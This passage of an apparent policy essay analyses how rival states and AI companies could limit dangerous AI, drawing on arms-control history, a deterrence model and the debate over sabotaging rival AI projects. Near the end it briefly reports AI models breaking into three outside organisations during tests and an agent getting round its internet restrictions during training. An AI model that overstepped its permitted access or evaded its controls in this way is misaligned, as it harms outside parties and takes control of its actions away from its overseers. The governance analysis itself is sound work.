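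This could have happened without bad intentions from anyone at OpenAI, and vetting the staff would not have prevented it. The victim detected the attack before OpenAI did. The damage was far below mass destruction, and one incident cannot show how often such failures will occur. But if a few laboratories are to hold capabilities too dangerous for everyone else, they need outside supervision of their experiments as well as limits on their customers. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks afterwards, but it made that decision itself.

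### What each safeguard can stop

Safeguards against careless officials may do little against a ruler who intends to stay in power illegally.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants | Searches of a particular person without good reason | The judge hears only the government's side, or one order covers millions of people |
| Separated powers | One branch of government acting alone | One faction controls every branch, or secrecy keeps cases out of court |
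| Expiry dates | Emergency powers that last through inertia | Legislators renew them routinely |
| Independent audit | Hidden errors and rule-breaking | Auditors lack access, or the ruler dismisses them |
| Rival monitors | A captured authority that hides abuses or uses force | The rivals cooperate with it or are too weak |

Judges decide whether to grant warrants based on what officials tell them. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general checked 25 FBI applications for national-security wiretaps against their supporting files. He found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of them, about 20 per application. The department later concluded that almost all of the errors were too minor to matter, but the judges had approved the wiretaps without knowing about them.

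When a power has an expiry date, those who want to keep it must win a vote to renew it. Congress has repeatedly renewed the power behind the FBI's searches, usually for several years at a time, but in March 2020 it failed to renew the law once used to collect call records. A power with a 90 per cent chance of renewal every five years has only a 12 per cent chance of lasting a century, though a ruler who controls the legislature can make renewal certain.

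Auditors need protection from the people they audit. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the oversight board that had examined the call-records programme, leaving the board without enough members to issue official reports. A longer fixed term would not help if the president can dismiss members at will. Choosing auditors from several branches of government, or from several countries, would make it harder to remove them all at once.

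Rival monitors are the only safeguard in the table that could still work after a ruler had captured the courts and legislature, but they must be genuine rivals. American and British intelligence agencies share what they collect, and in 2015 a British tribunal ruled that the arrangement for receiving American data had been unlawful until the government disclosed the rules governing it. The proposed active shields would rely on powers that distrust each other more than these two allies do.

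The existence of separate countries can protect disclosure even if they have no formal system for monitoring one another. In July 2013, under pressure from the British government, editors at *The Guardian* destroyed the London computers that held Snowden's documents while officials from Britain's signals intelligence agency watched. The newspaper had copies in the United States and continued its reporting from New York.

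## Will competitors accept limits and keep them?

Rival governments can expose each other's abuses, but their rivalry can also undermine restraint. A government giving up a dangerous technology may fear that a rival is secretly keeping it, and so have a reason to keep some too.

### When cheating pays

Take a power that has promised not to build a certain weapon. If it builds one in secret and nobody finds out, it gains *G*. If the others find out, it loses *L*, through sanctions, retaliation or the collapse of the agreement. Call the chance of detection *p*. Cheating then brings an average of (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*, while keeping the promise brings nothing. The threat of punishment deters cheating when:

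*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

With *L* fixed at 3, the necessary chance of detection rises quickly with the gain:

| Gain from undetected cheating | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 100 | 97% |

A gain of 20 or 100 might represent a weapon that its owner expects to settle every future conflict. Heavier punishment would help in theory. If the gain *G* is 20, raising the penalty *L* from 3 to 60 brings the necessary chance of detection back down to 25 per cent. But other powers may not dare to punish whoever has a decisive weapon. If that cuts *L* to 1, the monitors have to catch 95 per cent of cheats.

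Such a weapon also makes honest powers nervous. A government that might lose its independence if a rival cheats may break the agreement first because of a rumour, while one with little to lose can wait for proof.

The model leaves out the value of future dealings. If detection would also end trade and cooperation worth 10, *L* rises from 3 to 13, and the chance of detection needed to deter a violation that would gain 20 falls from 87 to 61 per cent. The prospect of losing trade and cooperation does little to restrain a government that expects to dominate its partners anyway.

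It also ignores the danger that cheating poses to the cheater. If building the weapon carried a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would inflict a loss of 300 on its builder, the expected loss of 30 would outweigh a gain of 20 even with nobody watching. But the danger only deters builders who believe in it, and people who badly want a weapon tend to underestimate the risk of accidents.

Mistaken accusations weaken an agreement. If monitors catch 87 per cent of cheats but also accuse 10 per cent of honest states, and one state in ten is cheating, slightly more than half of all accusations will be mistaken. Honest states then have less reason to stay honest, since they may be punished anyway. With *G* at 1 and *L* at 3, a 10 per cent risk of wrongful punishment raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 25 to 32.5 per cent.

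Leaders act on the gain they expect, which may be far from the real one. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents differing views on how much a country would gain from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would let anyone safely attack a nuclear power, because the attacker could not rehearse the strike under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect them from outside networks. Karl Mueller of RAND replies, in effect, that a false belief that a strike would succeed could still start a war. He advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military value, but admits that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to do so.

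### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, signed it and then expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to develop medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it, and some respected American scientists found the meat story plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

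The Soviet Union was unlikely to be caught breaking the ban on biological weapons, and the punishment turned out to be mild, so even a small military gain could justify cheating. After Vladimir Pasechnik's defection in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme, Britain and the United States still pressed Moscow mostly in private, because they did not want to endanger their improving relations with Mikhail Gorbachev.

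Some of the Soviet scientists also thought the United States was cheating. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were running a secret programme until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. Regular inspections might therefore have both exposed Soviet cheating and shown Soviet officials that the United States really had given up its biological weapons, as President Nixon announced in 1969.

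Governments spent more than six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the system would miss determined cheats while exposing defensive research and companies' secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) similarly argues that arms agreements are scarce because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state under inspection. That balance is very hard to strike for a laboratory that could make either a vaccine or a weapon.

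The convention has had some value. Nearly every country has joined it, and the United States government accuses only a few of running offensive programmes today. But most armies have little use for a weapon that acts slowly and may infect their own troops, so most members give up little by accepting the ban. The ban would be harder to sustain if new techniques made such weapons precise and reliable.

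### A limit that rivals kept

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each side inspected the other's bases and stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories.

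Missiles were easier to monitor than biology would have been. A missile is large and has few innocent uses. Because none were permitted, finding even one would prove a violation, and an inspector could measure a crate leaving the factory without learning how to build what was inside. The chance of detection, *p* in the model, was therefore high. The gain from cheating, *G*, was low because each side could still hit the same targets with missiles from submarines or longer-range missiles on land.

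Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American intelligence officials later said that Russia had begun secretly developing a banned missile by the mid-2000s, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The timing suggests that inspections mattered, but Russia also had other reasons to break the limit, including the growing number of Chinese missiles, which the treaty did not cover. Even so, the limit held for well over a decade between powers that had spent forty years preparing for war with each other. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits the INF Treaty and three others with stabilizing the competition between East and West.

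Vaynman argues in a 2026 book on arms control that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can also make agreement possible. States that expect their rival to deceive them may then take a calculated risk if inspections are intensive. The INF Treaty seems to fit, since Gorbachev had been in power for less than three years when he signed it.

For arms control, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe consider AI much more like biology than missiles. In their chapter of the RAND collection, they say it lies in a "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses look alike and both are spread throughout the economy. A government could disguise military work as commercial work, and inspectors thorough enough to find it would also see trade secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI recognizable instead of trying to limit AI itself. The leading states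 and companies would form a cartel that could, for instance, require distinct hardware for military AI. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from large markets. The plan could help revive limits on armed drones, but states that benefit from hiding their weapons would have the same incentive to evade the cartel's requirements.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies less on promises. Hendrycks and colleagues expect no great power to stand by while a rival builds a superintelligence that could dominate all others. The threatened power would first spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly, for example by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres and, as a last resort, fire missiles at them. Knowing this, each power would hold back from a bid for dominance. The paper calls the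 arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) threatens to stop an AI project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that this is feasible because advanced AI currently needs enormous, hot and expensive data centres that are hard to bury, and because security at most laboratories is lax. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the activity most worth deterring to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human help.

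These threats don't stop a terrorist who has a copy of a dangerous model, so the strategy also tries to keep dangerous capabilities away from non-state actors. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would guard model weights against theft, and safeguards would stop customers from using hosted models to make weapons.

MAIM depends on each side knowing what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government might miss the breakthrough that lets its rival win, or mistake ordinary work for a breakthrough and attack without cause. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries these risks, and that their plan would reduce them through talks, inspections and gradual escalation. They are right that governments would be afraid even without MAIM, but a policy of sabotage encourages frightened governments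 to act on the poor information they have.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a difficulty that is probably more serious. A state loses roughly as much by stopping its project under threat as by carrying on until it is sabotaged, so even a one-in-five chance of escaping sabotage may make carrying on look like the better choice. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, that warnings might steer it away from the riskiest methods, and that its persistence would reveal its intentions. This is a good defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but a less convincing reason to expect that no state would race.

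Critics also doubt that governments could agree where the limits lie, or notice in time that a rival had crossed one. David Abecassis suggests that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. They also point out that vague threats can work, since the United States has never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought down its power grid. But a blackout is obvious to everyone, while companies will probably automate research gradually, and a foreign spy would have trouble telling when people stopped being in charge.

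*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's summary, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that victims could reliably identify an attack or respond to it. They also doubt that either the United States or China could get far enough ahead to dominate, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs no retaliation, and that recursive AI development could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If Wildeford and Delaney are right about the lead, sabotage would risk war to prevent dominance that neither country could achieve anyway.

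The plan could also become more dangerous as security improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed. This is hard to reconcile with the other half of the strategy, which requires laboratories secure enough to keep thieves out. A company might be able to secure its model weights while leaving its power supply exposed, but few governments would willingly leave a vital industry open to a rival's attack.

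Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not entirely encouraging, because after the 2025 bombing inspectors could no longer confirm where Iran's enriched uranium was. Sabotage that destroys equipment can also end the access outsiders need to monitor a programme.

Other writers at RAND would rather reduce how much a country would lose by coming second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making a country's AI industry resilient enough to withstand attack, much as protected nuclear forces made the Cold War more stable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. If a country can survive a rival's breakthrough, the rival gains less from cheating and the country has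 less reason to strike first. Resilience doesn't require a treaty, but it would have to be strong enough to convince the rival.

### What the AI companies did in 2026

Companies, like governments, watch their competitors anxiously. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company without such a lead has an understandable excuse, since it would lose customers by pausing alone and might delay the danger by only a few months. But if every company reasons this way, none will pause unless it is comfortably ahead.

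That summer both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks after its models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions during training. The company then paused other training and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved a model planned for release in October.

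These pauses cost money, and OpenAI made them while it had one of the strongest models in the world. They show that a company will sometimes stop without waiting for its competitors. In each case, though, the company's own systems had got out of control and it risked lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it would have had good reason to stop even without rivals. The harder test is whether a company would also pause over a model that obeys its developer perfectly but would help a customer kill a million people.

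On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Evaluators inside the companies could make broken promises easier to detect. Coordinating the pace is much harder, because it works only if the other leading companies join, and competitors who agree to slow down may also need protection from competition law.

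On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, so a company that broke it would mainly risk its reputation. If that loss were worth half as much as the gain from cheating, and a company that was caught also lost the gain, auditors would need to catch two-thirds of violations to deter them. As of early October, the accord was too new to show whether a company would keep its promises while a competitor pulled ahead.

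### Washington and Beijing

In late September the United States and China agreed to what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The two sides would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

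Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. As Bessent describes it, this commitment is broader than the one President Biden and Xi made in 2024, which affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. It would be very hard to verify, because observers abroad could not tell whether a general had studied a plan for an hour or approved whatever the software recommended.

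In its summary, the Chinese government promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs could test the truce. Bessent described the American technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

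The two governments have therefore begun to talk about accidents while each still tries to get ahead. These talks may make it less likely that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, but they do not limit what either side can build. A channel for reporting incidents also works only if governments are willing to report their own embarrassing failures.

### A shared interest in disarming individuals

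Rivals may find it easier to agree to keep weapons from terrorists than to limit their own. A great power gains almost nothing when a stranger learns to make a pandemic virus, and its own people could die. In the model, this means *G* is close to zero or even negative, so an agreement could survive with much weaker monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this shared interest when they combine rivalry between states with joint efforts to keep weapons from everyone else.

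Rival governments have worked together before to keep mass-destruction weapons from non-state groups. In April 2004 the United States, Russia and China joined the rest of the Security Council in voting for Resolution 1540, which requires every state to prohibit such groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In the 1990s the United States paid to secure nuclear material in Russia and to find peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists, whose poverty might otherwise have tempted them to sell their skills.

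Competing governments have less shared interest in restricting a weapon that can be aimed. During the 1980s the United States gave Afghan fighters portable anti-aircraft missiles to use against Soviet forces, then spent years trying to buy back the ones left over. A government might likewise tolerate hackers who attack only its enemies, or arm a friendly militia with drones. Giving anyone a contagious virus would be much more foolish. Cooperation should therefore be easiest on DNA screening and laboratory security, and harder on cyber weapons. Open-weight AI models fall in between, because a model that helps a country's companies win foreign customers may also help an amateur virologist anywhere.

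Enforcement could fail even if the great powers agreed. If laboratories in twenty countries could make the same pathogen, and each government had a 95 per cent chance of keeping it from private hands for a year, the chance that all twenty would succeed is only 36 per cent. The great powers would have to help weaker states pay for security, and each would prefer the others to pay. Terrorists could also get weapons from a government laboratory, through theft or a disloyal employee. An agreement that restricts individuals but leaves secret state programmes alone would not address that danger.

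Even so, an agreement to restrict what individuals can obtain need not reveal much about a country's armed forces. China could show American officials how its DNA suppliers check private customers without opening a military base to them, and the United States could do the same. The suppliers could also warn each other about buyers they had refused.

Governments that disagree about nearly everything else sometimes warn each other of planned attacks, though distrust can lead them to dismiss the warnings. In December 2017 Vladimir Putin thanked Trump for American intelligence that had helped Russia stop a planned attack in St Petersburg. In March 2024, while the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia, American officials warned Moscow that extremists might attack a large gathering such as a concert. Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed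 more than 140 people at a concert hall outside Moscow.
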